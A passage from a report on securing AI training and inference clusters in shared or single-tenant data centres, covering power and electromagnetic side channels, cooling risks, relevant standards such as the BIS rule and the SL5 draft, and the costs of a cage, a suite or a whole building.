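*Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) reports that the calculation phase takes up 55% to 80% of each cycle and that power use is lower in the rest. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) instead describes a brief spike when the GPUs exchange results. The shape of the power swings may depend on hardware and software, but both papers describe a regular rhythm across the whole job.

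*A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) reports that the power swings repeat at intervals ranging from one second to tens of seconds. It estimates the swing for one H100 chip at 667 watts, which is the difference between full power (700 watts) and idle (100 watts), divided by 0.9 to account for losses in the power supply. At that rate, 16,000 chips would swing by about 10.7 megawatts. This assumes that every chip drops fully to idle at once, so real swings may be smaller.

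**What someone at the server could learn.** *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) describes tests with a current sensor on the power supply of a single Nvidia H200. The researchers made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Their software distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen. They also tried four ways of disguising training as inference, and an improved detector still caught at least 99% of the training for three of them. *Energon* (2025) reports that the power patterns of transformers, the type of model behind most chatbots, vary with their size. Someone with a sensor in the right place could therefore learn what kind of work a GPU is doing and perhaps the rough size of the model, but these studies don't show that anyone could copy the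 weights this way.

A neighbour could learn much less. Islam and Ren's method took one reading a second, so it couldn't follow a training cycle shorter than two seconds. It might still show when a long training run starts, pauses or ends. Their test used ordinary servers with power supplies of 350 or 495 watts, and AI racks may behave differently.

**What the operator could learn.** The operator has meters on the tenant's circuits, so it doesn't need a side channel. A meter that records one average every 15 minutes can show the size of a cluster and when a long run begins. A meter that takes several readings a second could also show the rhythm of power swings during training. Inference may use smaller groups of synchronised servers and fluctuate less, according to *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026). A strong rhythm is therefore a sign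 of training.

If a tenant spreads one training job over several sites, the same rhythm appears in each site's power use. An electricity company that supplies all the sites may therefore be able to work out that they are linked, which neither the neighbour nor the operator can do. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) also examines what an outsider could infer from a whole building's power use, but it uses power data from a mathematical model because the researchers had no real measurements. Its results are therefore weaker evidence than the tests on the H200.

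For most tenants, the information at risk is when they train and on what scale. The timing probably deserves more protection, since a saboteur could use it to plan an outage for a moment that would hurt the tenant more.

### When the AI cluster disturbs its neighbours

An AI tenant can also disrupt the power it shares with others. Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues (2026) warn in *EasyRider* that GPUs can swing between full power and idle within milliseconds, and that this can damage transformers, generators and protective equipment on the grid. The problem could be worse on a building's backup generators, because the same swing is a larger share of what they supply. A tenant should ask whether the operator has tested the generators with a load that rises and falls as its training load does, since a steady load wouldn't show the problem.

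A tenant should address the risk of disrupting shared power and cooling before it moves in, because contracts like Equinix's allow only an hour to respond once its equipment interferes with others.

One remedy is to keep the GPUs busy during the gaps. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes software that runs meaningless calculations when the GPUs would otherwise be waiting for data. The software completely removed the training pulses from a large cluster's power use. The extra calculations use electricity and produce heat, but the tenant needs no new hardware.

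Jensen and colleagues instead smooth the power with filters and batteries in the rack, which requires no changes to the training software and wastes no energy on extra calculations. They tested a prototype rated at 10 kilowatts, a twelfth of what a 120-kilowatt rack needs, so a buyer should ask for results at full size.

Smoothing can also hide the rhythm of training from a neighbour or the operator's meters, though the overall rise in power when a run begins would remain. Batteries in the rack don't hide that rhythm from a sensor between them and the servers. Software smoothing might change what such a sensor records, but the H200 tests suggest that disguising training is difficult, so a tenant shouldn't count on smoothing for secrecy.

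### Can a neighbour pick up a chip's radio emissions?

All chips emit weak electromagnetic signals as they process data, and the signals vary with that data. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey of attacks that exploit such leaks, concludes that AI platforms, including GPUs, still leak information through power use and electromagnetic emissions despite hardware and software protections.

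In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) measured a GPU's emissions at close range and recovered model parameters from its Tensor Cores, the units that do most of its AI calculations. Earlier attacks had worked only on general-purpose cores. The team also detected a GPU's emissions through glass from 100 centimetres away. They examined whether such distant signals reveal the structure and weights of language models, but describe that work as exploratory and don't claim to have copied a whole model this way.

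A metre is enough to reach across a cage wall if the rack stands close to it. Steel mesh blocks some radio signals, but the openings in Equinix's mesh are too wide for it to block them well. As a rule of thumb, an opening reduces a signal's strength by a factor equal to the signal's wavelength divided by twice the opening's width. A 1.5-gigahertz signal, close to the clock speed of many data center GPUs, has a wavelength of 200 millimetres, so a 50-millimetre opening would only halve its strength (200 ÷ 100 = 2). An open top or a gap around the door would let more through.

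Extracting a model from a signal is much harder than detecting the signal, though. A neighbour would have to pick out one chip among dozens or hundreds nearby, and a large model is spread over many chips. Published methods therefore seem unlikely to let a neighbour steal a large model's weights through a cage wall. A neighbour could more plausibly learn that the GPUs are active, or something about the type of work they are doing.

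The published research may understate what a state agency can do. IAPS, an American policy institute, writes in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* that today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against side channels, and that outside researchers have trouble studying the chips because their designs are secret.

People who can get inside the enclosure pose a more immediate risk. A technician who hides a sensor in a server avoids the problems of distance and interference, so the supervision and seals that protect against other hardware tampering matter here too.

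### Building controls and liquid cooling

An intruder who got into the building management system could stop a cluster without using a side channel, by turning off pumps or raising temperatures in several tenants' rooms at once. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) warns that such systems become more important targets when the attacker is a capable state. According to IAPS, an attacker could also tamper with cooling or power equipment before it is installed.

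The tenant can't secure the building management system, but it can ask who has remote access, whether contractors share accounts, and whether staff can run the cooling by hand if the software fails. NPSA advises operators to agree with customers on what will happen during maintenance, including work on this system. It also recommends avoiding wireless fire detectors and similar connected devices, because an attacker could set one off to help with a second attack, perhaps by releasing the electric locks.

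Another tenant could also deliberately overload the shared cooling with heat. Operators often estimate a tenant's heat output from its power meter, but Shao, Islam and Ren found in *Heat Behind the Meter* that a server with a built-in battery can produce more heat than the meter suggests. They built a prototype and simulated a small 8-kilowatt site, where an attacker renting a tenth of the capacity caused overheating for more than 3% of the year. They consider the attack fairly easy to detect, for example by measuring temperature and airflow where the air leaves the servers. At a large site, the attacker would need far more batteries.

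*Reduced Cooling Redundancy* describes a related attack in which someone runs heavy workloads in a cloud data center to overheat servers. The heat can create hot spots around neighbouring machines and even make the cooling fail. An AI cloud company has this problem inside its own enclosure because its customers choose the workloads.

Liquid cooling leaves less time to react when cooling fails. Typically, a coolant distribution unit pumps liquid through the racks and passes the heat to the building's water through a heat exchanger, so the two liquids never mix. Suppose the building's chilled water stops but the unit keeps circulating the same 100 litres of water through a 120-kilowatt rack. Heating a litre of water by one degree takes about 4.2 kilojoules, so the water warms by 20°C in about 70 seconds (100 × 4.2 × 20 ÷ 120). If the pumps stop as well, the chips overheat even sooner, and the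 servers have to slow down or switch off.

If two tenants share a coolant distribution unit, a leak or contaminated liquid in one tenant's racks can shut down the other's. With separate units, each tenant's liquid stays separate, though both still depend on the building's chilled water. A tenant should have its own temperature, pressure and flow sensors, and set its training software to save a checkpoint as soon as they detect a problem, so that it loses minutes of work instead of hours.

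### Which protections to pay for

A small cluster in a cage gains most from dedicated circuits. The tenant should ask for a PDU that serves nobody else and, if possible, a UPS whose capacity the operator hasn't oversold. This prevents neighbours from overloading that equipment and keeps the tenant off the kind of shared wiring where Islam and Ren tested their attack. Some signal might still pass between PDUs on the same UPS. Large clusters often get dedicated circuits because of their size, but the tenant should confirm this on the single-line diagram.

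For liquid-cooled racks, a separate coolant distribution unit with a spare pump is the next priority. Two independent supplies of chilled water are better still, especially for an inference cluster that has to stay online. The owner of a training cluster with recent checkpoints may be able to accept an occasional shutdown and could reasonably spend the money elsewhere.

Limiting access to meter data costs very little. The operator needs the readings for billing and safety, but the contract can restrict who sees them, how long the operator keeps them, and whether it may pass them to suppliers or publish them. Detailed readings can stay with the engineers who run the power system, while everyone else gets monthly totals. A tenant should also ask the operator to notify it when faster meters are installed.

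Power smoothing makes sense for a large training cluster mainly because it protects equipment and avoids disputes with the operator. An inference cluster probably doesn't need it.

Keeping racks away from the shared mesh costs little if the tenant plans for it. At ranges of a metre or more, doubling the distance roughly halves the strength of a radio signal, so moving the nearest rack from one metre to four metres from the mesh leaves a neighbour with about a quarter of the signal. The tenant can use the space along the shared wall for an aisle, storage or network equipment that handles only encrypted data. Proper shielding has to cover the walls, floor, ceiling and door, with filters on every cable that enters. Such shielding is hard to fit into a cage, and few data center standards require it outside classified sites, so it is worth considering mainly for a tenant that must defend against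 a capable state.

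## Deciding when to take a whole building

A tenant that takes a whole building no longer has to worry about neighboring tenants. It still has to trust technicians, contractors, suppliers and usually a landlord, and it takes on work that the operator used to do for all its customers. Whether this is worthwhile depends mostly on how much power the cluster needs and how capable an attacker the tenant has to stop.

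### What one tenant changes in each shared space

| Part of the building | What changes with one tenant | Who can still do harm there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entrances and corridors | Neighbours and their visitors are gone | Contractors, and the operator's and landlord's staff |
| Loading dock and storerooms | Every delivery belongs to the tenant | Drivers, dock staff, and anyone who altered equipment before it arrived |
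| Meet-me room | Carriers come to serve one customer | The carriers' technicians |
| Power and cooling | No neighbour can overload the plant or use it to estimate the tenant's load | Anyone who can control the building management system |
| Guards | They watch for one customer | The guards themselves, especially if they also work at other sites |
| Repairs | Very little | Whoever opens the servers |

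The biggest gain from taking a whole building is earlier detection. In a shared building, a caged tenant's first useful alarm is usually at the cage mesh. With only one tenant, guards can respond to anyone unexpected at the fence or in reception, long before that person reaches a rack. The outer walls also add to the delay an intruder faces, because nobody unconnected with the tenant has permission to enter.

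The meet-me room changes less when a tenant takes the whole building, because carriers still send technicians to repair their own equipment. If the lease gives the tenant control of the room, it can decide who escorts the technicians and what the labels show. Otherwise, the room is private but the operator's rules still apply.

Taking a whole building does little to protect against contractors and the operator's technicians, who have the most opportunity to alter a server or copy its data. The Foundation for American Innovation compared common security standards with the needs of AI training, assuming a data center with one owner and one tenant. It still found important gaps, unrelated to other tenants, in how those standards deal with suppliers' hardware, saved copies of models and the networks that administrators use to control servers.

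Leases also commonly let a landlord enter the building to inspect it, repair it, or show it to buyers and lenders. A tenant should ask for advance notice and an escort on every visit, and keep the landlord out of the data halls except in an emergency. It should also find out what happens if the landlord sells the building or defaults on a loan, because a new owner might bring in different maintenance companies.

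A tenant that takes a whole building may still share facilities and staff with other buildings. Buildings on one campus may share a gate, a substation or a guard post, as Equinix's SV11 does with the building next door. The operator may also run the cooling from a control room used for several sites. Before paying for sole use, a tenant should ask which people and systems also serve other buildings.

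### A single-tenant building with thousands of customers

When a cloud company rents a whole building, it is the only tenant, but thousands of other companies may use its servers. Several customers can share one server, each in a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer that the cloud company's software keeps separate from the others. A customer can also pay for a whole server, though another customer may have used it recently. Very large customers can reserve an entire cluster for years.

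Walls don't protect customers who share a server from one another, since they can exploit flaws in the cloud software from anywhere. A customer who rents a whole server might leave altered firmware behind for the next customer, unless the cloud company checks the machine in between. Even customers with separate servers may depend on the same storage and administrative network, and the Foundation for American Innovation warns that a break-in on that network can spread across a cluster.

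An AI developer with its own servers in a cage may therefore share less with other customers than one that rents cloud servers on a guarded campus. A developer that chooses the cloud should ask for servers that nobody else uses during the contract, and for a list of the storage, switches and management systems it would share with other customers. It should also ask how the cloud company erases and checks a machine before reassigning it.

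### The costs of being alone

A single-tenant building is a more obvious target than a shared one. An intruder in a shared building still has to find the right cage, while everything in a single-tenant building belongs to the organisation they are targeting. Public records may give the address, as they do for Denton. A saboteur could also attack the power line or the outdoor cooling equipment without entering the building.

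Construction is another weak point. Builders, electricians and pipe fitters work inside for months, often before the access system is running, and a device hidden behind a wall could stay there for years. Their employers also hold detailed plans of the building. In a finished colocation building, the operator completed most of this work before knowing which AI company would move in, so an attacker had less reason to interfere.

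The risk continues if builders fit out one hall while servers are running in another, as they may have to on a growing campus. The tenant should give the builders a separate entrance, put a solid temporary wall between them and the running servers, and inspect the spaces behind walls and ceilings before the builders close them. It should load model weights in a hall only after the crews have left and someone has changed the locks.

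The tenant also has to arrange its own guards or pay the operator to provide them. Staffing one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, which is 4.2 people on 40-hour weeks, or about five once holidays and illness are included. Two posts take about ten people. In a shared building, dozens of customers divide that cost. A tenant that cuts the night shift to one guard could end up less safe than it was in the shared building. Only one manager was on duty during the Chicago robbery.

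The same applies to engineers, who have to know the building's power and cooling well enough to keep it running. A tenant can leave this work to the operator, but then it has the same technicians as before.

### What published rules require

Two documents give specific physical requirements for buildings that hold advanced AI models. Neither requires a tenant to have the whole building.

| | US export rule (January 2025) | SL5 draft standard (March 2026) |
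| --- | --- | --- |
| Enclosure | No windows in server core areas | Continuous walls, floor and ceiling, normally without windows |
| Guards and alarms | Roving guards at all hours, or perimeter detection with a 15-minute response | Sensors at every entry point and motion detectors inside, with a response in 5 or 15 minutes |
| Unescorted access | Vetting that includes sanctions lists and past employers | The highest of five clearance levels, with two people present |
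| Model weights | Devices that no other organisation uses | An isolated network in one facility, with a physical limit on outgoing data |
| Other tenants in the building | No ban | Undecided |

In January 2025, BIS, the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, published a rule on the worldwide sale of AI chips. Its security terms applied to "validated end users", companies that BIS approved in advance to receive the chips. BIS borrowed three sections from the Defense Department's design criteria for secure intelligence rooms and required an outside assessor to certify each company's compliance every year.

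Its terms on model weights dealt with machines and data connections. The company had to store the most advanced weights on dedicated devices and limit how fast data could leave through any interface that gave access to them. If someone could extract the weights in six months or less, the company could offer access only through a narrow, carefully reviewed interface. A connection averaging about one megabit per second, slower than most home internet, is enough to extract a two-terabyte model in six months. Nearly every useful connection would therefore have needed a narrow, reviewed interface, whether the building was shared or private.

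BIS required checks on the company's ownership for ties to China and several other countries, but no checks on the other tenants in its building. A company could have met these terms while renting a suite next to an unknown tenant.

The security terms never had practical effect. They were due to apply from 15 January 2026, according to JD Supra. But the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). The law firm Pillsbury noted that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations a year later. BIS rescinded most of it on 19 November 2026, including the export category for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The dedicated-device requirement covered only weights in that category, so it no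 longer applies.

The new rule, which BIS (2026) announced on 15 November, concerns companies that use American chips remotely through data centers in third countries, but it could still affect the choice of building. Sellers now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data center that provides more than a set amount of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips.

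If BIS counts a whole colocation building as one data center, a tenant outside the US might have trouble getting chips because of its neighbours' customers. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, so the details may change. A tenant abroad should get legal advice on this before signing for shared space.

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI developers, security specialists and colocation providers, wants developers to be able to reach RAND's fifth security level (SL5) by 2028 or 2029. This level is meant to protect against the most capable states. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the attacker as equivalent to 1,000 skilled people working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

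Thiergart and colleagues base the physical requirements on ICD 705, the US directive for rooms where officials handle the most sensitive intelligence. Servers with access to protected information must be in a "Red Zone", an enclosure with no gaps in the walls, floor or ceiling. The zone needs radio shielding, filtered power and a mantrap at every entrance. These requirements are far stricter than those for an ordinary suite, but they apply only to the zone, which can be smaller than the building. Thiergart and colleagues expect some Red Zones to be in city offices, and they allow unprotected areas in the same facility if no network connects those areas to the protected information.

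They list as unresolved whether the systems holding model weights need to be separated by rack, room or building, and how to isolate power, cooling and fire suppression that serve more than one Red Zone. The US government standard they build on doesn't give an obvious answer either. It lists separate racks in one room, separate rooms and distant sites as possible forms of separation.

Some of the settled requirements would still be hard to meet in a shared building:

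- Anyone without the highest clearance needs a continuous escort from someone who has it. Equinix's staff can enter a restricted space immediately in an emergency, so a tenant would have to negotiate different terms.
- Cables carrying traffic from the weight systems need hardened conduit and alarms wherever they leave the zone, even if the traffic is encrypted. In a shared building, that could mean alarmed conduit through corridors and cable routes that other tenants use.
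- Guards must respond within 15 minutes if the protected material is locked in approved containers, and within five if it isn't. Racks of running servers probably fall under the five-minute limit.

The response limits greatly affect how long the walls must hold. In the earlier delay calculation, an intruder needed three minutes inside to remove a server's drives. The wall would therefore have to hold for more than 12 minutes after the alarm if the response took 15 minutes, but for just over two if it took five.

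The protected network's only outside connections are encrypted links to other protected sites. A cluster on it gains almost nothing from colocation's main attraction, the many carriers and clouds in the same building. The draft is mainly for developers that use AI to do their own research, so a tenant that serves the public from its cluster couldn't follow all of it.

It is also only version 0.1. Each company's own security chief or site manager would certify its facilities, and Thiergart and colleagues say it is unclear whether that gives enough assurance compared with government approval.

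NIST's July 2026 draft, SP 800-239 (Guo and Tomlinson), won't help a tenant choose a building yet because it covers the computing systems and leaves the site, building, power and cooling controls, suppliers and staff to a related initiative. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), notes that the draft makes operators, tenants and model owners jointly responsible for security in shared facilities, but puts more of the emphasis on operators. Wiley Rein expects contracts to adopt NIST's recommendations, as they did earlier ones.

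More security standards may be coming. The programme for a July workshop at NIST (2026) lists talks on a framework for an AI data center security standard, a RAND standard for security level three, and "AI705", a version of ICD 705 for AI data centers. None of the three seems to be public as of early December 2026. RAND's standard could be the most useful to tenants in shared buildings, because level three covers threats from criminal groups and insiders, and few of those tenants can realistically aim for level five.

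### The case for a hardened suite

A tenant in a suite can spend its money on security close to the servers. The tenant can strengthen the walls, put its own locks on the cabinets and supervise every repair, while the operator provides the guards, generators and loading dock. The tenant's measures protect against technicians and contractors as well as neighbours. The tenant can also move in much sooner than it could with a whole building, and a burglar may not know which suite to target.

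A tenant in a shared building can strengthen only what the operator allows. The floor may not support a thick concrete wall, the UPS may serve other customers, and pipes to a neighbour's room may run through the ceiling. The operator might agree to changes now and refuse the next request, or rent the adjoining room to someone the tenant would not have accepted. These limits are serious for an AI company that expects a state to target it, but they matter much less if the likely attacker is a thief or a dishonest technician.

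### The case for a whole building

A tenant with its own building can design the fence, walls, power and cable routes together. It can meet strict standards during construction instead of adding shielding to a finished room, and Thiergart and colleagues warn that such work needs planning years ahead. The tenant also has room to grow, which matters because their draft requires each set of systems with access to the weights to stay within one facility. A developer following the draft couldn't take a second suite across town and connect the two directly.

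RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) goes further and proposes purpose-built facilities for running finished models even while under attack from the most capable states. They would have strictly separated systems and data diodes, which let data through in only one direction. RAND thinks they could be built now with existing technology, but recommends them only for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because they would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. A developer that updates its models every few weeks might find those limits unacceptable.

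The strongest argument against taking a whole building is that the tenant may pay for control it never uses. If the tenant leaves the guards, repairs and access system to the operator, an insider has nearly the same opportunities as in a shared building. Taking a whole building for security makes sense only if the tenant also has the staff to run it differently.

### Where AI companies have put their clusters

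The largest AI clusters, such as those at Denton and Meta's Prometheus, mostly have halls or buildings of their own, while Sharon AI in Sydney and the cluster in Equinix's SV11 share theirs with other tenants. Power probably explains most of the difference. Public reports rarely describe the walls or identify who has keys, so these examples are better evidence of what companies can get and afford than of what is secure.

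### Eight racks in a cage, a suite and a building

Suppose a company runs a valuable model on eight of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks (576 GPUs and 960 kilowatts in total). Even in a cage, the racks would need a high-density colocation service with liquid cooling.

The rents are Digital Realty's averages for the last quarter of 2025: $282 per kilowatt per month for leases of up to one megawatt, and $181 for larger ones. They don't distinguish cages from suites. The other figures are assumptions:

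- The shared building has 20 other tenants with 15 badge holders each, and four of those tenants would share a hall with the cage.
- The operator has 40 employees and contractors who may need to enter the enclosure, and the AI company has ten employees who do.
- The smallest suitable building has five megawatts, and the company has to rent all of it.
- The operator's 40 people also maintain that building, and the company adds ten guards to cover two posts, at $40 an hour.

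| | Cage | Suite | Building |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neighbours' staff who can walk up to the enclosure | 60 | 300 | 0 |
| Neighbours' staff who can see the racks | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| People with a way in | 50 | 50 | 60 |
| Cost per year | $3.2 million | $3.2 million, plus stronger walls | $11.6 million |
| Time to open | Weeks, if the cooling is ready | Weeks, plus perhaps a few months for the walls | At least 14 months |

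More neighbours can reach the suite than the cage because its corridor is open to all 20 tenants, but they see only a wall. Taking the whole building keeps all of them out, but the new guards raise the number of people with access from 50 to 60. If the company stayed in the suite and restricted routine entry to five of the operator's technicians, that number would fall to 15. The operator could still send others in an emergency, but the company would know to investigate each time.

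The cage or suite costs $282 per kilowatt per month for 960 kilowatts. The building costs $181 per kilowatt per month for 5,000 kilowatts, plus about $700,000 a year for guards. These figures exclude the servers, and electricity where the tenant pays for it separately. The building costs about $8.3 million a year more, or nearly $42 million over five years, which could instead pay for extensive wall reinforcement and supervision. If a two-megawatt building were available at the same rate, the difference would be about $1.8 million a year.

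The waiting times are less certain. TeleGeography's 2017 figures suggest days or weeks for space in an existing building, but vacancies are now much scarcer and liquid cooling can add months. The whole-building figure comes from Denton, where about 14 months passed between when the city amended the power agreement and the report of 16,000 working GPUs. Core Scientific already had the buildings and a power supply there, so a new building on empty land would probably take longer.

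For these eight racks, the suite is the better choice unless the company expects an attack by a capable state. The cage saves only the cost of the walls, and it leaves the racks in view of 60 strangers. The building takes more than a year to open, and most of the money would pay for power the company doesn't use.

The premium for taking a whole building shrinks as the cluster grows. A tenant with a three-megawatt cluster would still pay about $5 million a year more for the five-megawatt building than for a hall of the right size. But a cluster of 16,000 GPUs needs about 27 megawatts, which would rent for about $59 million a year at the larger-lease rate whether or not the tenant shared the building. Two guard posts would add only 1.2% to that. A tenant that expects to grow from the smaller size to the larger could rent a hall now and negotiate an option on the rest of the building. It wouldn't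 pay for the empty space until it needed it, and the operator couldn't fill that space with other tenants in the meantime.
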